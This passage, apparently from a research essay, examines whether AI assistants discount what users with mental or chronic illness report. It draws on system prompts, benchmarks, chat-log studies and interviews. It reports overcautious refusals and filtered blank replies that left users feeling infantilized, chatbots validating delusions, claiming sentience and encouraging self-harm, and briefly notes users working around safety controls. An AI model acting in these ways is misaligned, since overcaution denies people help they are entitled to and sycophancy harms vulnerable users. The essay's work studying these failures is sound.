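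The September rules against diagnosing and explaining users are the strongest protection against unsupported attribution in these prompts. Because Claude depends on what users say and can't verify it, Anthropic concluded that Claude should speculate about them less, rather than doubt them more. A similar rule on eating disorders forbids Claude to blame someone's eating on a trauma or relationship they haven't named, and suggests asking what connections they see themselves. If the models in Goel and colleagues' audit had followed rules like these, they would not have told writers that their distress came from being immigrants.

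The rule on diagnoses doesn't apply once the user has raised the label, which is sensible because people need to be able to discuss their own conditions. But people who have disclosed a diagnosis are the ones at risk of diagnostic overshadowing. The user with chest pain has said they have had panic disorder for six years, so this rule wouldn't stop Claude from blaming the pain on the disorder, though the broader rule against claims about a user's mental state might.

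Anthropic also tells Claude that when crisis services or mental health care have harmed a user, it should accept that the encounter went badly but not agree that all future help will go the same way. This separates what the user witnessed from what they infer about future help. The approach works well for someone with one bad experience. But a person whom five doctors have wrongly dismissed has much better grounds for expecting a sixth to do the same, and Claude would do them a disservice by treating the five dismissals as a single unlucky visit.

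### Rules that can override a user's word

Under the Fable 5.1 prompt, Claude should treat adults as capable and respect their ability to make informed decisions. Some of the prompt's safety rules conflict with this aim. When someone mentions distress and asks for information that could be used for self-harm, including questions about medications, Claude should withhold the information and address the distress instead. This could save the life of someone planning an overdose. But suppose a user with chronic pain writes that the week has been miserable and asks whether their new tablets are safe with paracetamol. If Claude applied the rule too broadly, it would offer sympathy and leave out the information they need to avoid an accidental overdose.

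Under another rule, Claude should not tell people that self-harm works or helps them, "even when they say so themselves". *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the prompt with the Fable 5 version and shows that Anthropic added this line in the newer one. Breunig thinks the line is meant to counter the model's trained tendency to please people.

A user who says that cutting brings relief for an hour is reporting a feeling, and Claude can follow the rule without disbelieving them. It could acknowledge the relief and still decline to recommend cutting. The rule does not require Claude to insist that they felt no relief, and the user would know that such a claim was false.

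The same update removed an instruction not to encourage people to rely on Claude or keep talking to it. Breunig would like to see the data behind the removal, and speculates that the instruction may have caused conversations to end abruptly or, less charitably, reduced use of the product. The removal could make replies to lonely users less cold, but it also takes away a safeguard for users who are growing attached to the chatbot.

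### The reminder in long conversations

Anthropic can also add instructions during a chat. Its prompts list several reminders, including a "long_conversation_reminder", that it may send when a classifier fires or another condition is met. Anthropic adds the long-conversation reminder to the end of the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions in long conversations. Claude is supposed to follow the reminder when it's relevant and otherwise carry on as normal.

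The February, April and September prompts describe the reminder but don't quote it, so they don't show whether it mentions psychosis or tells Claude to be more sceptical. One good reason to have a reminder is that *DelusionEval* found that models responded worse to suicidal users when they had more of the conversation to read. The danger is that a reminder about mental illness would appear because the chat was long, not because the user had said anything strange. A user with a complicated illness will also have supplied more evidence in a long chat than in a short one.

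Anthropic tells Claude that it will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions. The rule is meant to stop users from faking permission by typing text that looks like a message from Anthropic. A side effect is that reminders can make Claude more cautious during a conversation but not less, so if Claude has wrongly taken a user for delusional, Anthropic could hardly use a reminder to correct it.

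Claude also reads instructions that aren't in its published prompts. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt doesn't mention. The model answered that Anthropic adds more blocks of instructions for features such as memory and web search. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this account explained how the model knew rules that the published text leaves out.

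The published prompts also apply only to Anthropic's own apps. A company that builds a symptom checker on Claude through the developer interface has to write its own instructions, and its users may have none of these protections.

### Anthropic's scores and its admission about pushback

In December 2025, Anthropic published wellbeing results for its Claude 4.5 models, which it had tested without the system prompt. The three models responded appropriately to 98.6 to 99.3% of single messages that showed clear risk of suicide or self-harm. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused 0.075% of harmless requests on these subjects, such as questions about suicide prevention research, and Haiku 4.5 refused none.

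A low refusal rate benefits users who want information, but it is weak evidence that Claude believes them. Claude can answer at length and still attribute a user's new symptom to an old diagnosis.

The models did worse in longer conversations. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. For these conversations, Anthropic also checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. An overbearing reply may discount what a user has said, but Anthropic's score combines overbearing replies with several other faults.

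To test for sycophancy, Anthropic gave its models real conversations, shared by users of older Claude models, in which Claude might already have been too agreeable. Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic says it had trained Haiku to push back more, and testers sometimes found the pushback excessive. It reduced this tendency in Opus and thinks this probably explains Opus's lower score.

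Anthropic saw both errors, giving in too easily and pushing back too much, and adjusted its training to trade one against the other. It published a score for the first but not the second. It also doesn't say whether Haiku pushed back against users' theories or against their reports of what they felt.

Results for later Claude models come from system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes with new models. Anthropic found very few unnecessary refusals in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but some decline in how they handled discussions of suicide and self-harm, which changes to the app's system prompt largely fixed. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as its predecessor on user wellbeing and had one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, rarely refused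 harmless requests. It gave undesirable replies to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent models, though the app's system prompt again helped.

Anthropic released the next version in November (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the 5.1 results no longer describe its newest model. They do show how much the instructions given to a model can matter, so two products could run the same Claude model and treat a suicidal user quite differently.

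### Real conversations that went wrong

Developers' scores summarise conversations that outsiders can't read, but *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses complete logs. The logs contain 391,562 messages and came from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or from their families. The researchers used a language model to label the messages with 28 codes for behaviours such as expressing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. The model's agreement with human coders was moderate and close to the humans' agreement with one another, so percentages based on its labels are approximate.

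Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings but in a few cases encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them about a third of the time. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

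This credibility excess had terrible consequences for real people. The logs also show why constant agreement is a poor way to respect testimony. One user discussed psychedelic drugs, misdiagnosed mental illness and new discoveries in physics before trying to found a church. Misdiagnosis is common enough that the user may have been right about it. A chatbot that praises every idea doesn't help such a person see that the misdiagnosis is plausible but the physics discoveries are not.

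The study can't show how common either error is. Moore and colleagues recruited people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, many through a support group, and excluded logs with no evidence of delusions. The average log has more than 20,000 messages, and a person whose assistant kept dismissing their symptoms would probably have stopped using it long before that. Even if this sample contained few dismissive replies, we could conclude almost nothing about users in general.

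### Crisis referrals

Another kind of test measures whether an assistant directs people in danger to someone who can help. Nix (2026) reported on one such test for TIME in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*. The underlying research, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), is less alarming than the headline.

Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. For each conversation, they also rewrote and extended a language model's draft list of criteria for a good reply. The final lists averaged about ten criteria. Three other models then used them to judge the replies of 25 assistants. The best assistant met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median met 71.4%.

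In 35.3% of conversations where an assistant clearly recognised the crisis, its final reply missed at least one resource or safety step that the clinicians had asked for. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no route, which suggests that the assistant recognised the crisis but offered no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations where it recognised one (35.3% × 5.5%).

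The scoring also counted only the last reply. In about a fifth of the longer conversations that Rein and colleagues examined, the assistant had mentioned a way to get help earlier but left it out at the end. That omission is sometimes dangerous, but repeating a helpline number after every message also has drawbacks, and this scoring rewards it. Longer replies also tended to score better. The leading model, whose replies had a median length of 747 words compared with 320 for the typical model, dropped from first to seventh when scores were adjusted for length.

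The results for particular skills show where the models were weak:

| What a good reply should do | Median model |
|---|---|
| Avoid shaming, condescension or nannying | 98.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% |
| Show empathy without flattery | 85.2% |
| Recognise the distress and its type | 82.5% |
| Give suitable crisis resources | 70.3% |
| Offer steps that reduce the distress | 46.0% |
| Make clear that it isn't a clinician | 8.3% |

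The near-perfect score for avoiding condescension suggests that current assistants do not routinely talk down to people in crisis. But a kind reply can discount what someone reports. None of the seven categories covers whether a reply treats the user's account as credible, although individual criteria could.

One model sometimes returned nothing, apparently because of a safety filter, leaving the user's whole account unanswered. It gave no reply in 34.2% of conversations in which the user's agitation was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. The filter seems to have been triggered more by how upset users sounded than by how much danger they were in.

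Other tests have found assistants too compliant. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. Most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent, sometimes in the same reply that urged the person to seek support. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic tested six models on role plays written by clinicians. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but missed risks that appeared subtly or developed over a long conversation.

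Someone who has learned to underplay their suffering may give only subtle cues, and a model that misses those cues has also failed to take in what the user said. Training models to read more into such messages would help some of these users, but it could bring back the unwarranted assumptions that OpenAI criticised in GPT-5.2 Instant.

### Errors that the scores leave out

One example of what these tests would miss is the reply to the user with chest pain: "That sounds like a panic attack. They can feel different each time." The table gives its likely result on the measures that developers and outside testers have published.

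| What counts as a failure | Who measures it | Would this reply fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | Anthropic | No, it answers the user |
| Reinforcing a delusion | OpenAI, Anthropic, Transluce | No, it endorses no delusion |
| Agreeing too readily | Anthropic | No, it contradicts the user |
| Handling suicide risk badly | All of the above, Rein and colleagues, Mpathic | No, the user expressed none |
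| Condescension or nannying | Rein and colleagues | Probably not, if the tone is kind |

A test of medical accuracy might mark the reply as wrong, but it wouldn't show that the model had discounted the user's statement that this pain was different. The contents list of one recent Anthropic system card includes two mental health evaluations, one on suicide and self-harm and one on disordered eating. It also includes the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a standard test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people in short invented scenes. That benchmark comes closer to testing for testimonial injustice, but the people in the scenes are not the user, and nobody is reporting a symptom to the model.

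The published scores therefore give developers more reason to correct an assistant that believes users too much than one that believes them too little. Lawsuits add to the pressure towards caution. Moore and colleagues note seven filed against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide.

User feedback can reveal some problems that the scores miss. OpenAI learned about GPT-5.2 Instant's tone from feedback, and says such problems don't always show up in benchmarks. But feedback works best for faults that users notice. A user who believes a reply that wrongly attributes their chest pain to panic has no reason to complain, and may even rate the reply highly for calming them down.

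## What users with mental or chronic illness say about assistants

Users can report things that developers' scores miss, such as whether a reply felt like a judgement, what they left out of a message, and why they gave up on an assistant. They can't report mistakes they haven't noticed. Researchers have many users to ask. According to *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, 66.2% of 511 psychiatric outpatients in Hong Kong had used general-purpose chatbots for emotional concerns.

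Most of the research consists of interviews with 10 to 20 people, so it is better at showing what can happen than how often it does.

### A listener that doesn't judge

Users most consistently praise chatbots for letting them talk without fear of judgement. For *The Typing Cure*, Song, Pendse and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 people from around the world who had used chatbots for mental health support. Seventeen reported a diagnosis, in some cases a self-diagnosis. One man discussed erectile dysfunction with ChatGPT and one woman discussed thoughts of revenge, subjects they were uncomfortable raising with other people. A therapist had once revealed another man's secrets, so he liked that a chatbot would never do this.

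The chatbots in those interviews are now very old, but newer studies report the same thing. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management* (Yoo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested Zenny, a chatbot running on GPT-4o, with 17 Americans diagnosed with depression. One woman said she worries about judgement even with a therapist or friend, but didn't have to think about that with Zenny. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. A third did so because they feared other people's judgement, and 42 of the 53 were satisfied with the conversation.

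This matters for testimony because a person who is ashamed of a symptom may tell only an assistant about it, which at least gives the assistant a chance to respond.

Even therapists can prefer a model's replies to another therapist's. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took 90 questions from a public website where licensed therapists answer strangers, and paired one therapist's answer to each question with an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate the answers, without mentioning AI until the ratings were finished. Participants found the models' answers clearer, more respectful and more supportive, and neither group was good at telling which answers came from a model. Still, 74% said they would rather get support from a human therapist if they needed it.

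The therapists were rating their own profession's work, so the public's ignorance of good therapy can't explain the result. But Wang and colleagues did not select the 150 people for any illness, and the raters had not asked the questions themselves. An answer can seem respectful to an outside reader and still miss what the person who asked most wanted someone to notice.

TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental* describes an experiment in which Ryan Raimi and his colleagues showed nearly 2,000 people the same messages between a therapist and an invented client with depression. People who thought the therapist was a chatbot found the messages more judgmental than the others did. When Raimi asked why, people said that a chatbot's sympathy about loneliness seems insincere because it has never felt lonely.

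Wang and colleagues hid the source and Raimi revealed it, which may be why they got opposite results. Some complaints about scripted sympathy are therefore about who is speaking, and better wording won't fix them. Others are about the wording itself, as when a woman in Song and colleagues' study laughed at how often ChatGPT told her "that's understandable". In another interview study, *It happened to be the perfect thing*, most participants found chatbots understanding and patient, but most were also sometimes frustrated that the chatbots didn't listen well, for example when replies were irrelevant or too long.

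### People with illnesses that doctors often doubt

An assistant could help people whom doctors have disbelieved a lot by taking them seriously, or hurt them a lot by repeating what the doctors said. Many people have this history. In *Patient-Made Knowledge Networks* (2026), for instance, people with long COVID describe doctors who used normal test results to deny that they were ill. But none of the studies of assistants discussed here set out to recruit people whom doctors had disbelieved.

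In the study closest to this topic, *The Labor of Storytelling* (2026), Goel, Mott and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans with chronic illnesses, including lupus, fibromyalgia, endometriosis and chronic fatigue syndrome. Participants described their illness to an experimental chatbot, which listed the statements it had extracted so that they could check them, and then drafted an explanation for a doctor, employer or relative.

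The list had an effect the researchers hadn't expected. A woman with suspected Crohn's disease said it made her feel "really understood and heard". A woman with endometriosis found it empowering to read her own experience in the first person, and said it made her feel she should at least try to speak up. Another, who has both endometriosis and chronic fatigue syndrome, called AI a "very good listening doctor". Doctors often doubt people with these illnesses, and these women may have valued the chatbot because they had been disbelieved before, but that is a guess about their histories.

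An assistant can also make a patient's testimony to a doctor more accurate. One participant with lupus records her bad days in ChatGPT. When a doctor asks how she has been, she first says she has been fine, then checks the record and finds that her blood pressure has been up for a week.

However, a person can feel believed even when their report hasn't influenced the advice. The list showed the woman with suspected Crohn's disease that the software had recorded what she said, but not that it would use the information. An assistant could write, "You've noticed that this pain is different from your panic attacks," and go on to recommend breathing exercises. The user might well feel heard, but the advice would be the same if they had never mentioned the difference. Goel and colleagues raise a related worry, that people with chronic illness may come to rely on an assistant as much because it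 seems to understand them as because it has proved competent.

A sympathetic reply can also contain wrong information. One participant in Yoo and colleagues' study once asked ChatGPT how many people with borderline personality disorder, which often involves self-harm, die by suicide. It wrongly answered about 80%. She thought it had confused suicide attempts with deaths.

### When the reply is a safety message

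Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied what happens when a chatbot refuses to engage or changes the subject. They surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had experienced a refusal. They then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users.

One man was chatting with a chatbot about ageing. He mentioned that he used to be able to have a couple of drinks without feeling tired, but now a single drink makes him very tired. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He hadn't asked for medical advice. The reply ignored his comparison of how his body reacts now with how it used to react, which he is in a better position to make than anyone else. He said the recommendation left him feeling "infantilized", and that the chatbot no longer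 seemed to be on his side.

A disabled woman in the same study said that the first refusal she received made her feel ashamed. She also objected to suggestions, such as taking a walk outside, that ignore some disabled people's limits. She was afraid that calling 988, the American crisis line, could bring the police to her door. Tang and colleagues note that crisis lines can trace callers and send police when they detect imminent risk, so her fear had some basis. If a user gives this reason for not calling and the assistant just repeats the number, it ignores relevant information about whether the user will call.

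Refusals can also leave people with nobody to talk to. A woman in Song and colleagues' study said she felt alone when she typed something about suicide and ChatGPT showed a red error instead of an answer. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, adolescents who had injured themselves complained that chatbots, including some built for therapy, cut off conversations about self-injury that they needed to have.

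The safety messages may have been right despite these complaints. One man Tang and colleagues interviewed was angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped talking to him and told him to get help. Looking back, he thought it had done the right thing and wished he had listened sooner. But he lives ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, so the advice was easier for him to follow than it would be for many people.

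Tang and colleagues also asked their survey participants to rate examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average rating of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Both averages are close to neutral, and with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. The examples came from news stories and Reddit posts, most of them negative, so one might have expected lower ratings.

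Other research focuses more on missed emergencies. In *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a systematic review, 21 of 27 studies reported that chatbots were poor at detecting crises. That count doesn't measure how often chatbots miss a crisis. The review also mentions a study in which safety features harmed users by ending conversations at critical moments.

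### Advice that changes when a user discloses autism

Autism is not a mental or chronic illness, but autistic people also have to decide whether to tell an assistant about their diagnosis. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured how disclosure affects models' replies, then asked autistic people what they thought of the effect. They collected 345,000 replies from six models to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go for drinks with colleagues, written with and without a sentence like "I am autistic".

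The models gave more cautious advice when users said they were autistic. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining a social invitation 74.4% of the time when the user mentioned being autistic and 15.5% of the time when the user didn't. Across the six models, which are now old, this advice was about 2.4 times as common when users disclosed autism. The models also steered autistic users away from dates, confrontations and unfamiliar choices.

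Wohn and colleagues tested whether stereotypes explained why disclosing autism changed the models' advice. They had users state a stereotypical trait instead, such as "I have poor social skills". If the models simply assumed that autistic people had these traits, stating the trait and disclosing autism should change the advice most in the same dilemmas. This was true for some stereotypes, but the average correlation for each model was only 0.01 to 0.33, so stereotypes seem to explain only part of the effect.

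Eleven autistic adults then looked at examples of the difference and disagreed about it. One was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, and said that some replies implied "the person is broken". Another thought the same advice made sense. A third appreciated the caution because she didn't want a chatbot to push her into burnout. Most said they would still disclose their autism when asking for advice about other people.

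Some participants changed their minds when they read the model's explanation. One woman had assumed the model was being condescending, but its stated reason was the autistic person's comfort. Such explanations are weak reassurance, since they may not describe how the model reached its answer.

Some change in advice after a disclosure is reasonable, because people usually disclose a diagnosis hoping for better advice. The users in these dilemmas were also undecided, so the models weren't contradicting anything they had said about themselves. Advising an autistic user to stay at home after they wrote that they enjoy parties would be much closer to testimonial injustice.

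### What users leave out

There is some evidence of testimonial smothering, or something like it, among users who want to avoid a safety message.

The most direct evidence of users rewording requests to avoid a safety response comes from Song and colleagues' study. Some participants wrote prompts to get around a chatbot's safety controls so that they could discuss their mental health in more depth. However, they were trying to say more, not less, and the study's most detailed example concerns sexual content.

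There is better evidence that people hold things back for privacy. Yoo and colleagues found that people with depression phrased their questions in general terms to avoid giving sensitive details. Participants said that companies might sell their data and that a leak could damage their reputations. One woman Song and colleagues interviewed worried that someone might find her chats and hold her self-harm against her. These people were not trying to avoid a helpline number, and a gentler safety message would not remove their concerns.

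Vague questions tend to get vague answers, and users may then blame the assistant for not understanding them. The chatbot Zenny advised a woman with fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain, to stay active, but she can't always do so. Zenny hadn't asked about her health first, so it had failed to seek her testimony rather than disbelieved it. Several participants said they wanted the chatbot to ask more questions before making suggestions.

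The autistic participants suggested other ways to manage disclosure. One recommended describing relevant traits instead of naming autism, and another suggested asking the same question with and without the diagnosis and comparing the answers. One man said he wouldn't disclose his autism at all, because the model might rephrase its answer. These are intentions and advice, so they don't show how often anyone does these things.

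Leaving out a diagnosis might protect a user from diagnostic overshadowing, but it can also leave out useful information. If a user with chest pain leaves out their panic disorder so that the assistant will take the pain seriously, they can't say that the pain is different from their panic attacks, which is the most informative thing they could have told it.

None of these studies documents people hiding suicidal thoughts from an assistant to avoid a crisis message. This behavior would not be surprising, since experienced psychiatric patients do something similar with doctors. But interviews may not reveal it, because people who hide such thoughts from a chatbot may also hide them from a researcher.

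### What satisfied users can tell us

In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 42 of 53 users were satisfied. This is limited evidence that assistants treat people in crisis well, because the survey was open only to people who had used a chatbot in a crisis, and the researchers asked each of them about one memorable occasion. The table shows how researchers found participants for several of the studies.

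| Study | Where participants came from | Did they have to be chatbot users? |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Social media, chatbot forums and support forums | Yes |
| Yoo and colleagues | A national registry of health research volunteers | Yes |
| Ajmani and colleagues | The website and newsletter of Mental Health America | Yes, in a crisis |
| Goel and colleagues (chronic illness) | Prolific, a site for paid research participants | No |
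| Wang and colleagues (the 150 members of the public) | Prolific | No |
| Wohn and colleagues | Autism mailing lists and Reddit forums | No |

People who gave up on chatbots after a bad reply are less likely to answer a call for chatbot users. Suppose 100 people try an assistant and 30 of them have a symptom dismissed. If 24 of those 30 stop using it and everyone else continues, a survey of the remaining 76 users will find that only six, or about 8%, had a symptom dismissed, compared with 30% of everyone who tried it.

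Non-users can have quite different opinions. The two of Wohn and colleagues' eleven participants who never used chatbots made some of the harshest criticisms, including the remark about Spock in the paper's title. In *I Don’t Trust AI*, almost all of the college-aged counselling clients agreed that crisis care should be left to trained humans.

Surveys may also miss the people whom assistants have failed most badly, including some whom the assistant treated kindly. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a woman who died after confiding only in ChatGPT. Someone in her position might have said in a survey that ChatGPT was the only place she could talk.

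Some of the satisfaction may also come from sycophancy. One woman in Ajmani and colleagues' survey turned to AI because she was having problems with her boyfriend, who was her only support. A chatbot given one side of a quarrel can please the user by agreeing, whether or not the user is right. Two-thirds of the respondents had used ChatGPT, and they answered in May and June 2025, before OpenAI's October update to GPT-5. Some of Song and colleagues' participants worried about constant validation and made a point of checking what the chatbot told them.

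Many people in Ajmani and colleagues' survey took a positive step after the conversation, such as turning to other people for support. That is better evidence of a benefit than satisfaction alone, although they might have taken that step anyway. People may also like a chatbot without recommending it. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that negative experiences were uncommon, but most of the students in one of its samples would not recommend chatbots for mental health. These students were studying applied psychology, which may explain their preference for professionals.

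Dismissing satisfied users altogether would be a mistake. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, argue that institutions treat people who form close relationships with AI as confused, and their accounts as symptoms instead of testimony. Their example is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026, when many users said they had lost something that mattered to them, and commentators cited their distress as proof of unhealthy dependence.

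Bye and Kuhlmann are right that distress at losing a chatbot doesn't prove that someone is deluded. But they leave open whether these distressed users are right about what the AI is, and users have much less authority about that than about their own loss. One participant in Goel and colleagues' study of chronic illness believes that AI has become sentient. He also said that AI-written text loses his humour and doesn't sound like him. His conversations with AI are poor evidence that it is sentient, but his belief that it is gives us no reason to doubt what he says about his own voice, which he knows well.

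## How to measure whether an assistant discounts testimony

To measure discounting, researchers need messages with claims they already know to be true or false, so they can count how often an assistant rejects the true ones and accepts the false ones. Users' reports that a reply felt dismissive are not enough, because those users may have been wrong about the facts, and others may feel believed but receive bad advice. Most parts of such a test already exist, though researchers have mostly tried them on other subjects.

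### Writing the messages

Each message needs one key claim and enough evidence for a careful reader to judge it. Suppose a user writes, "The new tablets are making me restless." In the version where the claim is true, the restlessness began two days after the dose went up and eased when the user missed some tablets. In the version where it is false, the restlessness began a month before the first tablet. The researchers record the real cause in a case file that the assistant never sees. Without clues such as the timing, no assistant could tell the two versions apart, so an assistant's failure to do so would not show that it discounts testimony.

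Researchers can also adapt real cases. Manoranjan and colleagues used exam questions and case reports because these have verified diagnoses, which collections of everyday medical conversations lack.

Reports of sensation, such as "it's a heavy pressure", need a different approach because nobody can write a convincing false version of them. A user who feels pressure is right about feeling it. Researchers can only check whether the assistant accepts such a report and whether the report changes its advice.

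The next step is to vary one fact about the speaker, such as a diagnosis of panic disorder, schizophrenia or lupus, and to include harmless facts for comparison. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, show why the harmless facts matter. They asked models how far to trust another participant's report about the colour of a chip drawn from an urn, and varied only the description of that participant. Models disregarded the report more often when the participant was described as left-handed, tall or late than when there was no description.

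The wording of the label matters too. When one of these models disregarded a report from a "Black" participant, it cited the participant's identity as a reason in 65% of cases. In the Spanish version of the experiment, the models never did so for participants labeled *negro*. A test of psychiatric labels should therefore try "I have bipolar disorder", "I'm bipolar" and "I take lithium".

Emotional tone is harder to vary because it affects the whole message. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) offers a method. It rewrote clinical cases in a patient's own voice, checked that the facts had survived, and found that models were less accurate on the rewritten cases. One problem was that models read metaphors as symptoms. Calm and frightened versions of a message about chest pain would need the same check, because "it's like a vice" adds a clinical detail as well as emotion.

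### Coding the reply and the advice

Human raters or a judge model then record whether each reply accepts, questions, reinterprets or ignores the key claim. They should also count blank and blocked replies. In the urn experiment, a safety layer blocked Claude Fable 5.1 from answering in 54% of sessions. It blocked 66% of sessions with a Black participant and 41% of those with a white participant. Researchers would miss this difference if they excluded blocked sessions.

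An assistant that asks a clarifying question has not rejected the user's testimony. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) point out in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* that safety tests often score clarifying questions as refusals. In a test of testimony, researchers could answer the question from the case file and code the assistant's next reply instead.

Openly sceptical wording should have its own code. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), which concerns medical notes, defines "doubt" as language that undermines a patient's credibility, for example by portraying them as untruthful or exaggerating. A kind reply that ignores the user's claim would contain no such language, so this code can't be the only one.

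Researchers should score the advice separately, for example on a scale from self-care to emergency care. They should also send each message without its key claim, such as "this is different from my panic attacks". If removing the claim changes the advice for users with no diagnosis but not for users with panic disorder, the assistant has discounted the claim when it came from users with panic disorder.

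Averages can hide this kind of discounting. In the urn experiment, each model rated the participant's reliability on a scale where 1 means always truthful and 0.5 means the report is worthless. GPT-5.6 Luna, using high reasoning effort, gave the same average rating, 0.77, to a Black male professor and a white male professor. But it disregarded the Black professor's report 27% of the time and the white professor's 10% of the time. The averages matched because it rated the Black professor as more reliable when it didn't disregard his report. Arnold and colleagues therefore report separately how often a model disregards a person and how reliable it rates them otherwise.

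They link this pattern to Fricker's testimonial injustice, but suggest it comes from training meant to correct prejudice rather than from prejudice. A model that has learned not to judge people by race may stop assessing anyone whose race it knows. Something similar could happen with psychiatric diagnoses, although this experiment didn't include any.

### Why acceptance rates mislead

Suppose a hypothetical model accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false claims from users who mention no diagnosis, but only 70% and 10% from users who mention one. Someone who looked only at the true claims would conclude that the model is unfair to users who mention a diagnosis, while someone who looked only at the false claims would conclude that it is better at catching those users' mistakes.

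Signal detection theory separately measures how well an observer distinguishes two things and how readily the observer says yes. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, the theory assumes that the observer says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the typical evidence for true claims and for false ones, in units of the evidence's spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two typical values. A positive c means the observer is cautious about saying yes.

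**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]**

H is the share of true claims the model accepts, and F is the share of false claims it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives -1.282 for 10%, -0.524 for 30%, 0 for 50%, 0.524 for 70% and 1.282 for 90%.

Without a diagnosis, d′ is 1.282 + 0.524, or about 1.81, and c is −½ × (1.282 − 0.524), or about −0.38. With a diagnosis, d′ is again about 1.81, but c is +0.38. The model distinguishes true claims from false ones equally well in both cases, but it requires more evidence to accept a claim from someone with a diagnosis.

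The table compares this with two other ways a diagnosis could affect the model. The overall rate is calculated on the assumption that half the claims are true.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accepted overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis | 90% | 30% | 60% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Diagnosis, stricter model | 70% | 10% | 40% | 1.81 | +0.38 |
| Diagnosis, less discerning model | 50% | 30% | 40% | 0.52 | +0.26 |
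| Diagnosis, less discerning but more lenient model | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.52 | −0.26 |

The stricter model and the less discerning one both accept 40% of claims, but they have different faults. The less discerning model has become much worse at using the evidence in the message. Perhaps it stops using the timing of the tablets once it has read the diagnosis. The fault in the bottom row is the easiest to miss, because that model accepts 60% of claims whether or not the user has a diagnosis. An audit of acceptance rates would find nothing wrong, although the model has lost most of its ability to tell when people with a diagnosis are right.

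An overly strict criterion and low sensitivity may need different fixes. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under many system prompts. The prompts strongly affected how willing the models were to refuse, but had only a small and inconsistent effect on how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. If models treat users' claims in a similar way, a better system prompt might fix the criterion but do little for sensitivity. This is only a guess, because refusing a request is a different task from believing a report.

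If a model accepts every true claim, z is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of true claims accepted and 1 to the total number of true claims, so that 50 out of 50 becomes 50.5 out of 51.

A test also needs many messages. With 100 true and 100 false messages for each version of the speaker, the shift in c in the example would be about five times its standard error. But the margin of error on the change in d′ would be about ±0.6, too wide to rule out a serious loss of sensitivity. Narrowing it to ±0.2 would take about 900 true and 900 false messages per version, and repeating the same messages can't replace writing new ones.

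Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives a sense of how much the prompt can matter. He used d′ to measure how well models tell AI-written German texts from human ones, before and after post-training, the stages that turn a model that continues text into an assistant. Post-training changed a model's d′ for a set of texts by an average of 0.43, up or down. Putting the question before the text instead of after it changed this measured effect by an average of 0.30.

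### When a stricter standard is fair

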